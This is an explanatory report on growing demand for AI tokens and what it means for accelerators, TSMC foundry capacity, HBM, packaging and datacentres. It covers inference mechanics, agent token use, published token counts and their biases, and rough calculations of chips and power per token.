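# AI token demand and the chips, foundries and datacentres needed to meet it

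## From a user's request to a chip factory

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text in tokens. A token is often a short word or part of one, and models that handle images and sound split those into tokens too. Training produces a model, and inference runs it to answer requests. Both use accelerators, chips built for AI computation, which are housed in datacentres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Accelerators depend on a few manufacturers, above all Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs.

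The world's ability to make enough chips to keep up with demand for tokens depends on every stage between the user and TSMC's factories, and some stages change much faster than others.

### What happens to a request

When a person types a question, software splits it into tokens and sends them to a datacentre. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes datacentres as warehouses that are full of specialised chips and draw as much power as small cities. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, models take far longer to process a request than the data takes to cross the globe, so companies can build far from users, in places where they can get power.

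The accelerator handles the request in two phases, which strain different parts of the chip. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. As *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025) describes, the chip looks up a list of numbers for each token, runs all the tokens through the model's layers in parallel, and stores two further sets of numbers, the keys and values, for every token at every layer. This store, the KV cache, saves the chip from reprocessing the whole prompt for every token of the answer. Because the tokens go through together, the chip can apply each of the model's weights (its learned numbers) to the entire prompt each time it fetches that weight from memory. The speed of prefill is therefore limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) notes that a single request can be enough to keep a prefill chip busy.

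The second phase, decode, writes the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the weights have to travel from the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its computing units (*A3C3*, 2026). Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights per token, at one byte each. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists eight stacks of HBM for Nvidia's Rubin chip and about 2 terabytes per second for a stack of that generation, so roughly 16 terabytes per second in all. Moving 100 gigabytes at that speed takes about 6 milliseconds, which limits one user's answer to around 160 tokens a second. The arithmetic, about two operations per weight, would take a tiny fraction of that time.

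Operators get around this by batching many users' requests, so that loading the weights once produces a token for each request. *InfiniLoRA* puts the number required at tens to hundreds of requests. The benefit is limited because each request has its own KV cache, which the attention step (where the model draws on the earlier conversation) must read separately. A bigger batch therefore adds memory traffic in that step without saving any, as *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) explains. The cache also grows with the length of the conversation. Because the two phases place such different demands on the hardware, many recent systems run them on separate pools of chips.

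A token is therefore a poor measure of work. A token that the chip reads in a short prompt counts the same as one it writes at the end of a very long conversation, but the two can take very different amounts of machine time.

### Why agents use so many more tokens

In a chat exchange, the model reads the question and the earlier turns, then writes perhaps a few hundred words of reply. Reasoning models also generate a long run of "thought" tokens before the first visible word. These are all decode tokens, which are slow to produce, and Ma and Patterson note that they delay the answer and strain memory.

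Agents increase token demand mostly by making the model read more. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, for example to open a file or run a test, and using each result to choose the next step. At each step the software sends the model the whole record so far, as *FlowPlan* (2026) describes for coding agents. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final record is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 2.5 million tokens in total, because it reads 2,000 at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total.

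In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect. They ran eight models from 2025 on 500 real software problems, four times each, and compared the token use with that of ordinary coding questions. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost. The paper calls the growth of input "exponential", but it is quadratic if each round adds a steady amount, as in the sum above. The ratios need some care because the three kinds of task came from different datasets, and a chat and a bug fix don't represent the same amount of useful work.

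Token use varies widely around the average. On the same problem, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The high-token runs kept viewing and editing the same files, and they weren't reliably more accurate. On identical tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The number of tokens per task therefore depends heavily on which model is used, and a new release can change it in a day.

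An operator can keep the KV cache from the previous call and skip the arithmetic for text that the model has already read. *FlowPlan* treats this as a saving in money that leaves the number of tokens processed unchanged. But caching also reduces the demand for chips, because an agent's 2.5 million input tokens do not all need fresh prefill.

TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the shift from answering queries to taking actions was bringing another step up in token use. In July, in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he also described a revival of demand for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators. Both kinds of chip are made with the same leading-edge processes, so the demand that agents create for each draws on the same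 factory capacity.

### What an accelerator consists of, and who makes it

Nvidia and AMD design accelerators for sale. Google designs its own, the TPU, with Broadcom, and Amazon designs Trainium with support from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the group's estimates of chip production. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud datacentres. None of these companies manufactures the chips.

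An accelerator is a package of several chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three critical inputs to it: advanced logic, HBM and advanced packaging.

Advanced logic does the computing. TSMC makes it on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm (12 inches) across, and cuts each wafer into dozens of accelerator dies. The industry measures foundry capacity in wafers per month and calls each generation of manufacturing process a node. TSMC's nodes run N5, N3, N2, then A16 and A14, and newer ones pack circuits more densely. The numbers are labels more than measurements, and marketing can make them more confusing. Nvidia's B200 and B300 are marketed as "4 nm" but belong to the N5 family, while Rubin moves to 3 nm, the node now in short supply. TSMC expects A14 to run 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or to use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, with close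 to 20% more density. Epoch AI's central estimate gives TSMC 90% of world capacity at 5 nm and below, with a range of 85 to 95%. Samsung and Intel are its main rivals.

TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest layers of a circuit. These machines project the pattern onto the wafer with light of very short wavelength, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The original N3 process had about 25 EUV layers, almost double the number in the older N5, according to the chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis. Each N3 wafer therefore needs more time on the EUV machines, which are the scarcest in the factory.

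Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They stack memory dies up to 16 high in the newest generation, and the stacks sit close to the logic so that data can move quickly. TSMC lists the base dies that sit under HBM stacks among the products that use its 3 nm capacity, so it has a part in HBM too.

TSMC then joins logic and memory with a packaging process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with shorter and denser connections than ordinary packaging allows. Analysts also count CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, but these wafers carry interposers, while logic wafers carry processors, and a factory can be short of one type and not the other. When packaging fails, working logic dies and memory stacks can be scrapped together.

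### How long each stage takes

Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long AI companies must wait for hardware at different scales of investment. The table combines the essay's figures with Epoch AI's production estimates and TSMC's statements.

| Stage | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finished logic wafer to shipped accelerator | about 10 weeks (range 8 to 14) | Epoch AI |
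| Delivery of chipmaking equipment, largely from ASML | 12 to 18 months | Epoch AI |
| Datacentre for hundreds of thousands of GPUs | 1 to 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Very large datacentre or power plant | 2 to 3 years | Epoch AI |
| Major upgrade of an existing fab (chip factory) | about 2 years | Epoch AI |
| New fab | 2 to 3 years to build, 1 to 2 more to ramp up | TSMC |
| New node, from development to high volume | 5 to 7 years | TSMC |

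The ten-week lag given at the top covers one to four weeks of testing and dicing, then about eight weeks of packaging, assembly and final tests. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives twelve weeks for the same lag, which suggests the figure is rough. Both estimates start when the wafer leaves the fab, so they exclude processing time inside it.

Build times vary the most for datacentres. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, while Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion to take four to five years. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, though some of those dates were projections. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell of a building in most US markets, and cites the property firm JLL for an average wait of four years for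 power.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show work on the land, and by then a developer may have spent years arranging an electricity supply. It then assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, to fit out the building, install racks and connect the network.

Fabs take longer to build, and extra money speeds them up less. Wei told analysts in April that there were "no shortcuts." By TSMC's figures, a fab takes three to five years to go from groundbreaking to full output. Epoch AI separately estimates four to five years for a new cutting-edge fab. TSMC is also using quicker methods, converting N5 tools to N3 work and shifting load between nodes, but a converted tool no longer makes N5 wafers.

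TSMC can also pull dates forward a little. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's October call, says its second Arizona fab will start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. The April plan was for the second half of that year, and the building was already complete, so the gain is a few months at most. The report also says a newly announced 3 nm fab in Tainan is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. That looks faster than Wei's rule allows, unless work on the site began before the announcement. After volume production starts, a fab still has to ramp up to full output.

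### Guessing demand years ahead

Token demand can grow without the delays that slow chip supply. A company can turn a chat product into an agent with one software release, and its users' token consumption can multiply before ASML ships an extra lithography machine.

If TSMC decides at the end of 2026 to build a fab on a new site, by its own figures the building will be ready between late 2028 and late 2029, and the fab will reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. The chips will then need packaging, as well as datacentres whose construction began at least a year earlier. To choose the fab's size, TSMC therefore has to estimate in 2026 how many tokens people will want around 2030 and how much computing each token will take. Errors compound over that period, so a forecaster who gets each year's growth factor wrong by a fifth is out by a factor of about two after four years.

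Epoch AI expects the problem to worsen with scale. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to lead times, and it says investors prefer to expand in steps, checking the returns on each before paying for the next. It acknowledges that political will or automation could shorten the waits, and that the true effect might be half as large.

TSMC forecasts demand mainly by asking its customers. It now engages with them at least two to three years in advance, according to the January 2026 earnings call as reproduced by SemiWiki, and it also questions their customers, chiefly the cloud companies. Wei said in July that every customer tells the truth as they see it, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive. Some demand is probably also counted twice, since two rival chip designers can each plan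 in good faith on winning the same order. TSMC therefore compares the totals with its own judgement, which Wei admitted might be wrong. It also checks on the datacentres, down to the buildings and the racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

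## Token counts and what they measure

The token counts that companies publish are the closest thing to a public record of AI demand. Each company chooses what to count, when to publish and which unit to use. Google has reported tokens per month and per minute, OpenAI per minute, and the router OpenRouter per week. The counts all rise several-fold a year when converted to the same unit, but they cover very different things. Much of the volume may be text that no user asked for or that a model has already read.

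### The public series

Google publishes the broadest count. At its I/O developer conference in May 2026, it reported a monthly volume of over 3,200 trillion tokens across all its products. According to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026), the figure was 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. The volume therefore grew about 49-fold in the first year and just under sevenfold in the second.

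Growth was uneven in the second year. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites 980 trillion tokens a month for mid-2025, and Chrome Unboxed reported 1.3 quadrillion that October. The count doubled in about two months and then rose by only a third in roughly the next three. Google's user base can't have doubled that fast. It seems more likely that Google switched on a new feature, or a model that uses more tokens, across products with billions of users.

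Google separately reports the traffic of customers who call its models from their own software through an application programming interface (API). In *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, Rijo (2026) lists this traffic by quarter: 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then over 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion, and nearly 32 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The last rate is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month. If Google's all-product total includes API traffic, the API made up about 24% of the total in October 2025 and between 22 and 30% in May 2026, and Google's own products made up the rest.

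EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) gives a newer figure for one model. Customers sent and received 100 trillion tokens through the Gemini 4 Neon API from the model's launch on November 18 to December 4. That averages 4.3 billion tokens a minute over 16 days, though some of the traffic presumably moved from older Gemini models.

OpenAI (2025) reported a rate of 6 billion tokens a minute on its API platform in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, recorded the keynote's figure for 2023 as 200 million a minute. That is a thirtyfold rise in about two years, or roughly 5.5-fold a year. A later figure of 15 billion a minute dates from 2026, but its date is too imprecise to calculate a growth rate.

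Microsoft's disclosures are harder to use because they cover growth and large customers but not total tokens. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), a scenario analysis from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, cites growth of about 30% a quarter in the tokens that customers process on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building on AI models. At that rate, token use would grow 2.9-fold in a year. An investor's blog post, *google earnings q4 2025*, reports that Microsoft expected more than 250 customers to process over 1 trillion tokens each in a year, which implies a combined total of at least 21 trillion a month.

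The same post shows how easily token counts over different periods can be confused. It concludes that Microsoft's threshold is ten times higher than Google's, based on Google's statement that nearly 350 customers each process more than 100 billion tokens. But the statement, as quoted there, doesn't give a period. If Google meant a month, the two thresholds are nearly the same. The post also labels 430 trillion tokens an annualised rate for Google's API, but 10 billion a minute adds up to that many every month.

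OpenRouter lets developers send requests to their choice of many companies' models through one connection. Matsuoka calls it the most useful neutral sample across vendors, and puts its traffic at about 5 trillion tokens a week in spring 2025 and over 31 trillion by late May 2026. For China, Matsuoka relies on unofficial third-party trackers, which show about 30 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025 and close to 180 trillion by February 2026.

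| Series | What it covers | Earlier figure, tokens per month | Latest figure, tokens per month | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | Search, apps and, apparently, API | 480 trillion (May 2025) | 3,200 trillion (May 2026) | 6.7× | Thurrott |
| Google API | Customers' calls to Google's own models | 307 trillion (Q3 2025) | 1,400 trillion (Q3 2026) | 4.6× | Rijo |
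| OpenAI API | Developers' calls, without ChatGPT | 8.8 trillion (2023) | 263 trillion (Oct 2025) | about 5.5× | Willison |
| Microsoft Foundry | Customers' use of the platform | no total | no total | 2.9× (from one quarter) | Matsuoka |
| OpenRouter | Requests routed to many vendors | 22 trillion (spring 2025) | 135 trillion (May 2026) | 4 to 6× | Matsuoka |
| China, all providers | Third-party estimate | 910 trillion (mid-2025) | 5,500 trillion (Feb 2026) | about 15× (from eight months) | Matsuoka |

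Adding up the rows would count some tokens twice, because OpenRouter forwards requests to companies that count them again. More than half of its traffic goes to Chinese models. The growth rates also depend on the start and end dates. Google can report sevenfold growth for the year from May 2025, but its total grew at an annualised rate of about 11-fold until October and 4.7-fold over the next seven months. China's 15-fold rate is annualised from eight months of growth and is not a forecast.

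Litowitz and colleagues estimated that the world used about a trillion tokens a day in mid-2024, or 125 per person. Google's total for May 2026 comes to about 13,000 a day for each person on Earth.

### What goes into a count

The headline figures don't separate input from output. Litowitz and colleagues warn that some published numbers cover only the tokens a model generates, while others cover everything it processes. In February 2024 OpenAI reported that it generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 130 billion output tokens. Yet its 2023 rate for the API alone was 200 million tokens a minute, or 288 billion a day, more than twice the later figure for the whole company. This is probably because the API figure includes the text that customers send in.

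Input has probably become the larger share of tokens as agents have spread. The 50-step task described earlier, for example, adds 2.5 million input tokens. Caching can lower the bill without necessarily lowering that count. EconoTimes notes that the price customers pay for Neon depends on whether they send or receive the tokens and on how requests are cached.

OpenAI's heaviest internal user consumes about 100 billion tokens a month, and the company has found someone outside who uses even more, its chief executive Sam Altman said in Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). A rate of 100 billion tokens a month is about 38,000 a second around the clock. Fewer than 90 users at that rate would match the volume of OpenAI's entire API in 2023.

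A provider that counts every token its models generate includes the reasoning, or "thought", tokens that users never see, while an outsider who works from visible words, as Litowitz and colleagues did with the 2024 figure, misses them. Switching from an ordinary model to a reasoning model can therefore raise a provider's count even if users ask the same questions and get answers of the same length.

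Images and video don't have a natural equivalent in words. Matsuoka gives 350,000 tokens for a ten-second generated clip, which at three-quarters of a word per token equals about 260,000 words of text. A service that makes a million such clips a day adds 350 billion tokens to its daily count. Another company's software might divide the same clip into a very different number of tokens.

Google's total also includes the summaries it places above search results, which it generates even if the user only glances at the first link. Generating them takes chip time, so their tokens belong in a measure of datacentre work, but they are weaker evidence of what people want because users neither asked for the summaries nor paid for them.

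### Why the trackers may overstate demand

Matsuoka builds on this last point to argue that the headline trackers overstate underlying demand, and gives five reasons. In the acknowledgements, Matsuoka credits the critique to review comments from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and says the paper was drafted with Anthropic's Claude. Both systems come from companies whose prospects the paper assesses. The reasons should still be judged on their merits, and newer figures allow a partial test.

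The first reason is that suppliers add volume themselves, through features such as search summaries and AI tools in office software. Matsuoka says this volume measures "product strategy, not willingness to pay." It could explain a good part of Google's total, but much less of the growth. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the all-product total rose 2.5-fold. API traffic, which outside customers choose to send, had risen 2.3-fold by the first quarter of 2026 and 3.1-fold by the second. If injected summaries were driving the increase, the API's share should have shrunk, but it did not.

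Substitution can also raise a token count without raising total usage. A company that switches from calling a model directly to calling it through OpenRouter adds to OpenRouter's count, and a customer who leaves OpenAI for Google adds to Google's. But Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have all reported rapid growth, which can't all have come from customers switching among them.

Matsuoka also points to subsidies, especially in China's price war, where providers sell tokens below cost. Serving these tokens still uses chips, but some of the demand would vanish at normal prices, which is a good reason to doubt that the volume will last. That doubt applies most to China's growth rate, the highest in the table.

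The fourth objection is about token quality. On OpenRouter, agent traffic overtook human traffic around February 1, 2026, and an agent's request used about fifteen times as many tokens as a human's. Matsuoka regards much of this as redundant re-reading, which companies will cut first when they start to economise. At that ratio, a platform with only human traffic could double its token count by adding one agent request for every fifteen human ones, which would raise the number of requests by only 7%. But only part of the re-reading is waste, because an agent needs a file in its context to fix a bug in it.

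Lastly, Matsuoka argues that the measurements were taken when growth was unusually fast. Use of agents rose sharply in early 2026, so projecting forward a growth rate from the middle of that year assumes that the fastest growth will continue. Companies also publish token figures mainly when the figures are spectacular. Microsoft's practice of giving a growth rate and a count of big customers, but no total, is consistent with this.

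After allowing for all five biases, Matsuoka puts underlying growth at two- to threefold a year, compared with four- to sevenfold in the trackers, and thinks growth is already slowing. This is a judgement, since the paper doesn't estimate the size of each bias. A bias in the level of a count affects its growth rate only if the bias itself is growing. Matsuoka also argues that in the second quarter of 2026 companies switched from using as many tokens as possible to using as few as they could. If so, growth rates from before the switch would no longer describe the market. Matsuoka proposes two quarters of later data as a test.

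Google's API traffic rose 40% in the third quarter of 2026, against about 38% in the second. At the third-quarter pace, it would grow 3.8-fold in a year. Google's growth hadn't slowed by September, but one quarter at one company can't show whether growth is slowing across the industry, and Google may have gained customers from rivals.

### Counting dollars instead

Matsuoka proposes tracking revenue alongside tokens. Datacentre owners need revenue to repay their lenders, and two tokens that put a similar load on memory can sell for very different prices. In late May 2026, output from Anthropic's top models cost about $25 to $30 per million tokens on OpenRouter, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), cost 9 to 18 cents. The average across OpenRouter was on the order of $1. If growth came mostly from cheap tokens, datacentres could fill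 up while revenue stalled, which Matsuoka treats as the sign of a coming crash.

Companies rank very differently by tokens than by revenue. Anthropic handled about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens but collected about 42% of the money, so it earned nearly six times as much per token as the other companies did on average. The average across all OpenRouter tokens was about $1 per million, which puts Anthropic's at roughly $3.80. That is far below its list price for output, which is consistent with most of the tokens being cheaper input.

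Anthropic's wider sales give the strongest evidence that people will pay for agents' tokens. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, reported that the company added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026, driven by its coding agent, Claude Code. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so monthly sales were about $500 million higher than in January. At $3.80 per million, that would buy about 130 trillion tokens a month, close to everything OpenRouter carried in May. The conversion is very rough, because many Claude Code users pay by subscription rather than per token. But unrequested summaries or free samples are unlikely to explain an increase that large.

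The evidence from Google's accounts is more mixed. Revenue at Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI models to businesses, grew 82% in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and 103%, to $30.71 billion, in the third (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). API tokens rose 4.6-fold over the year to the third quarter. If API sales had grown as fast as the rest of the division, revenue per token would have fallen by more than half.

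Cloud revenue covers much besides API calls, including storage and rented computing. At OpenRouter's average price, 32 billion tokens a minute would bring in about $4.2 billion a quarter, or a seventh of the division's revenue. Google's real average price could be well above or below that. But growth in Cloud revenue sped up between the two quarters, and the division's operating margin rose from about 24% to 36% in a year. A business selling most of its output below cost would struggle to produce those margins, although this is not evidence about prices in China.

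By contrast, revenue from Search and related products rose 12% in the third quarter, while Google's total token count had grown nearly sevenfold in its last reported year. Rijo quotes Pichai describing the company's approach to AI in Search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization." The AI summaries may protect the advertising business by keeping people on Google, a benefit that AI sales figures would not include. But no one has yet shown that customers would pay separately for the tokens in those summaries.

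Revenue also has faults as a measure of demand. Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen sharply. Litowitz and colleagues cite a drop from $60 to 6 cents per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024. At that level of ability, customers could have bought a thousand times as many tokens without any increase in revenue. Some revenue also comes from customers that the seller has funded. Matsuoka cites estimates of more than $800 billion in arrangements where, for example, a chip supplier invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. The supplier's revenue from that company depends partly on its own willingness to invest.

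### Demand served and demand wanted

The five biases Matsuoka describes all make token counts overstate real demand, but scarcity makes them understate it. A provider can only report the tokens it had the machines to process, so in a shortage its growth rate reflects how fast it added chips and made them more efficient. The total excludes unmet demand from customers who hit a usage limit or never got an account.

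Chiam and colleagues wrote that Anthropic would have added more revenue in February with more compute. They had asked every neocloud (a company that rents out AI chips) they knew for a small cluster and found none available. Short-term rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. This supports the claim that some demand went unserved, but the analysts did not estimate how much. They also sell models of the shortage to subscribers, so a second source would be useful.

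Anthropic later leased the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 datacentre, with over 200,000 accelerators, for about $1.25 billion a month, according to Matsuoka. A company with idle machines would have no reason to sign that lease. Matsuoka draws the opposite lesson from the sellers, arguing that xAI and Meta, which is also starting to rent out computing, have concluded that they don't need all their capacity. Both readings can be right, since Anthropic may have had too little computing while xAI had more than it needed. In that case, the shortage was partly a problem of how chips were distributed between companies, which leases can fix faster than new factories can.

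Demand for tokens also depends on price. Altman told the same livestream audience that cost concerns had become a "huge issue," Axios reported. Matsuoka cites reports of firms using up a year's budget in months, and a survey in which about 60% of enterprises said they were throttling their AI spending. These customers would buy more tokens at a lower price. Their economising may also reduce the number of tokens used per task while the number of tasks keeps growing. Matsuoka therefore classes it as an efficiency gain and proposes tracking tokens and dollars per task, which would separate the two effects.

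The published totals can't do that, but they do show roughly how fast demand is growing. Excluding China's estimate, the latest rates in every series are between about threefold and sevenfold a year, and paying customers account for much of the growth. That range is uncomfortably wide for TSMC, which has to decide the size of a factory about four years before it reaches full output. Over four years, token volume would grow 81-fold at the lower rate and about 2,400-fold at the higher one. Even a correct token forecast wouldn't be enough to determine how many chips are needed.

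## Engineering estimates of chips and power per token

Engineers turn a token forecast into a chip forecast by multiplying and dividing a few numbers. Some of these, such as a chip's peak speed, are public, but others, such as the size of the leading commercial models, are trade secrets. A rough calculation is still useful because it gives the scale of the answer and shows which unknowns could change it most.

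### From tokens to chips, megawatts and wafers

For every token it reads or writes, a model performs about two arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight: one multiplication and one addition. Many recent models use only part of their weights for any one token, so engineers count "active parameters", parameter being another word for weight. Three formulas lead from there to the factory:

- chips = (tokens per second × 2 × active parameters) ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation)
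- megawatts = chips × power per chip
- wafers = chips ÷ good chips per wafer

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice.

A service that handles 10¹⁵ tokens a month, a little under a third of Google's reported volume for May 2026, processes about 3.9 × 10⁸ tokens a second. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and the service needs 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Nvidia's B200 peaks at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation the service needs 57,000 of these chips, and at 3% it needs 570,000.

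The power estimate uses 2 kilowatts per chip, which covers the accelerator and its share of the server, network and cooling. That could be low. Epoch AI gives about 1.1 gigawatts for computing power equal to roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100. The B200 is more than twice as fast, so it would need about 3.6 kilowatts if it did the same work per watt. Newer chips do more work per watt, so 2 kilowatts is a reasonable round number.

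To estimate a wafer's output, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dies that fit on it by the share that work and the share that survive packaging. It estimates that 50 to 85% of dies work on advanced nodes, with large dies at the lower end. If a wafer holds 60 large dies, each chip uses two, 70% of dies work and 95% of packages succeed, the wafer yields about 20 good chips.

| | 30% utilisation | 3% utilisation |
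|---|---|---|
| Chips | 57,000 | 570,000 |
| Power at 2 kW per chip | 114 MW | 1,140 MW |
| Energy per token | 0.00008 Wh | 0.0008 Wh |
| Logic wafers | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| Share of TSMC's 5 nm output, Q4 2025 | 0.5% | 5% |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that TSMC shipped 576,000 wafers of the 5 nm family in that quarter. Even the bad case needs only a small part of one quarter's output. The operator buys those wafers only once, and the chips last for years, so 2,900 wafers provide a quadrillion tokens every month over that time.

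TSMC's orders therefore depend more on how fast token volume grows than on its level. Suppose volume grows fivefold in a year and nothing else changes. The operator in the 30% case must buy another 230,000 chips, made from about 11,400 wafers. If volume grows by 50% the following year, the operator needs 143,000 more chips, so its orders fall by more than a third even though token volume is still rising.

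A monthly total also doesn't show peak demand. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (Abera and Chen, 2026) uses records of real requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud, in which the number and length of requests vary over short periods. The paper's control system forecasts token demand and switches servers on and off to match. That saves electricity, but the operator still has to own enough servers for the peak. Providers don't publish a ratio of peak to average load. If it were two, the 30% case would need 114,000 chips, unless the operator made users wait. Operators can fill the quiet hours with training or non-urgent jobs, which spreads the cost of the spare machines. Forecasters should also check whether the utilisation figure is a whole-day average, which already includes the quiet hours, or comes from a benchmark at full load, which doesn't.

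### Why a chip may reach only 3% of its speed

The arithmetic formula works well for reading prompts. For writing, the time per token depends on memory:

- time per step = (bytes of weights + users in the batch × bytes of each user's KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth
- tokens per second = users in the batch ÷ time per step

Reading 100 billion one-byte weights from memory takes 12.5 milliseconds on a B200, compared with about 6 on the Rubin chip in the earlier example, which has about twice the bandwidth. With one user, the B200 therefore produces 80 tokens a second at 0.36% utilisation. Ignoring the KV caches, it needs about 8 simultaneous users to reach 3% utilisation and about 84 to reach 30%. A difference in how busy the servers are could therefore explain the whole tenfold gap in the worked example.

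However, large batches slow responses for each user. Tom's Hardware describes the tradeoff as picking two of "fast, big, or cheap". An operator that sells quick responses has to run smaller batches and buy more chips to produce the same number of tokens.

Estimates are harder for models that activate only part of their weights for each token. These models do less arithmetic per token, but different users' tokens need different weights, so a large batch loads nearly all of them. The models therefore need a bigger batch before the reduced arithmetic increases throughput.

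### What benchmarks show

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) is the best public attempt to put all of this together. It models Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. It assumes that each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

Reading the prompts takes about 1 millisecond of the rack's computing time per user. To write 1,000 tokens, the rack loads 500 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times, which takes 0.87 seconds regardless of the number of users. Loading the caches adds half a millisecond per user. Operators can overlap reading and writing, so that the rack processes the next batch of prompts while it writes the current answers. Memory then limits the speed until about 870 users share the rack, and arithmetic limits it after that. With 25,000-token prompts, arithmetic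 becomes the limit at only 130 users.

Epoch AI also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. This triples token generation speed at a given batch size and increases total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

In theory, the rack should produce more than 600,000 output tokens a second. Epoch AI then adjusted the model to fit 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. The tests come from InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs continuously across hundreds of chips (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026, *InferenceX v2*). In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimate to 400,000 output tokens a second. That figure is an extrapolation, because the fastest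 tests used far fewer chips than a full rack. The unadjusted model had also overestimated the test results fivefold on average.

Those 400,000 output tokens come with 3.2 million input tokens. At 64 billion FLOP each, the full 3.6 million tokens a second use 32% of the rack's peak 4-bit speed. The output tokens alone use 3.6%. So the 30% and 3% cases can describe the same machine doing the same work, with the input counted in one and left out of the other. (Against the 8-bit speed in the worked example, both percentages would roughly double.)

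Scaling Epoch AI's rack estimate to 100 billion active parameters gives about 24,000 chips to serve the quadrillion tokens if the total includes input, and 217,000 if it covers output only. Multiplying a published token count that includes input by the hardware needed per output token will therefore overestimate the chips required several times over.

Epoch AI's worldwide estimates also change when they include input tokens. They assume that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 are running Kimi K2.6.

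| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Long prompts cut output fortyfold but the total less than threefold. Epoch AI treats every request as a single turn with a fresh prompt, so an agent that keeps its KV cache between steps should do better than the bottom row. SemiAnalysis now tests that kind of work with its AgentX benchmark, which runs long coding sessions with many turns, according to *About InferenceX*.

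Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. The last column of the table implies that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could process 13 to 35 times as many. That much capacity is hard to reconcile with the usage limits and sold-out clusters of early 2026.

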